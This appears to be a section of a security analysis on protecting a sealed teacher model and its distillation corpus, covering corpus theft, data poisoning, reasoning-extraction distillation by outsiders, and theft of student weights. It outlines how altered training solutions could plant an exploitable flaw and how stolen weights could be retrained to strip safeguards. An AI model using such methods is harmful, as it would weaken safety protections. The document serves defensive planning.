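The SL5 draft calls for protecting a model's outputs against reverse engineering as well as distillation. This is hard to do for a sealed teacher if the student trains on an ordinary cluster outside. The teacher's weights are protected by guards, inspected hardware and a cable that limits how much data can leave, but the corpus of its outputs sits on servers that many engineers can reach. A state that wants the teacher's abilities would probably try those servers first.

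The corpus may also contain the teacher's full reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum notes companies typically obscure from users because it makes such good training data. The small job consists of 800,000 examples of this full reasoning.

Keeping the corpus and the training cluster in the middle zone would help, as would deleting the corpus once the student is trained. But deletion would give up the savings from reusing the corpus for later students. A developer could keep solutions to the hardest problems under stricter control and leave the bulk rephrased text on ordinary servers, since ordinary models can produce similar text.

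The draft asks developers to protect the integrity of these assets as well as their secrecy, and an attacker who can reach the corpus might prefer to alter it. A few thousand changed solutions among 800,000 would be hard to notice and could teach the student a flaw that the attacker can use later. The developer can guard against this by having the enclave sign each batch of text and checking the signature just before training.

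### Distilling the public students

Outsiders can copy a student without stealing anything by training their own model on its public answers, often in breach of the terms of use. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a growing concern. Its February 2026 brief describes direct attempts to draw out a model's reasoning and less obvious ones, such as asking the model to improve someone else's reasoning or to explain how it would grade an answer. The main targets are mathematics and science, coding with tools, image understanding and general reasoning.

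The Forum worries most that the copy will inherit the original's abilities without its safety training. For example, a model distilled for coding could keep skills useful for cyberattacks but learn little of the original's tendency to refuse to help with them.

The brief is better evidence that developers are worried than that the copies are good. It names no company, gives no figures for the accounts or answers such campaigns involve, and doesn't measure how capable a copied model became. The Forum represents companies that lose business when rivals copy their models. It says the outcome depends on how many answers the copier can get and how much computing power they have for training, so a well-funded rival would have an advantage over a small group.

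Detection is difficult because ordinary customers also ask for explanations, grades and training examples. The public service imagined earlier, which produces 500 billion tokens a day, generates as much text as the small job in under 12 minutes. A copier who collected that much over 90 days would receive about 0.009% of the service's output, and could spread the requests across many accounts.

A sealed teacher is better protected from copying than a public one because a copier can question only the student. The copier gets answers that are only as good as the student, and can't ask the teacher about subjects the developer left out of the student's training.

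A state attacker might be able to steal the student's weights instead of questioning it, because the student runs on public-facing servers with weaker protection than the enclave. The attacker would then have everything the student can do, and could retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer planning for a top-tier attacker should assume this may happen.

### If the student is nearly as good as the teacher

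The enclave protects only the abilities that the teacher has and its students lack, so it protects less as the students learn more. If $R$, the measure that Nie and colleagues used, is 100% for some skill, the student has gained all of the teacher's advantage in it, and sealing the teacher no longer keeps that skill from anyone who can get hold of the student.

Published results come close to this for some skills. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash scored slightly higher than its teacher on the AIME mathematics competition ($R$ of about 104%) but well below it on web research. NVIDIA's reasoning specialist nearly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on most of the benchmarks NVIDIA lists.

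Both students were closer in size to their teachers than the example student is to its teacher. A student a tenth of its teacher's size may lag further behind, especially on long and difficult tasks. Scores near a benchmark's maximum can also hide a gap, because two models that both score 94% may differ widely on harder problems.

A student can also closely match its teacher's probabilities without matching its abilities. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, the students trained on full logits closed 99% of the distance to the teacher's probabilities but gained only 56% of its advantage in maths. Other students gained 28% of that advantage while their probabilities moved further from the teacher's. Comparing probabilities therefore wouldn't show the developer what an attacker would gain from a student. The developer has to test the student on the skills that matter, such as finding software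 flaws.

If the teacher is dangerous mainly because of one skill, the developer can leave that skill out of the corpus and check that the student hasn't picked it up indirectly. The check matters because skills overlap. For example, a student that learns to fix difficult bugs also learns something about finding them.

Stolen teacher weights would still be more useful to a thief than a good student. The thief could have the teacher write new training text on any subject, including those the developer left out, and could use the weights as the starting point for a more capable model. A stolen corpus would contain only the answers to questions the developer had already asked.

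The advantage of stealing the teacher over relying on its student shrinks with time. Suppose that a year after finishing the teacher, the developer releases a student that matches it in every important respect. Someone who stole the teacher after one month would have had an 11-month lead over everyone who relied on the student, while someone who stole it after 11 months would have had a lead of only one month. By then, the developer may well have a newer teacher in the enclave, which would be the model most worth stealing.
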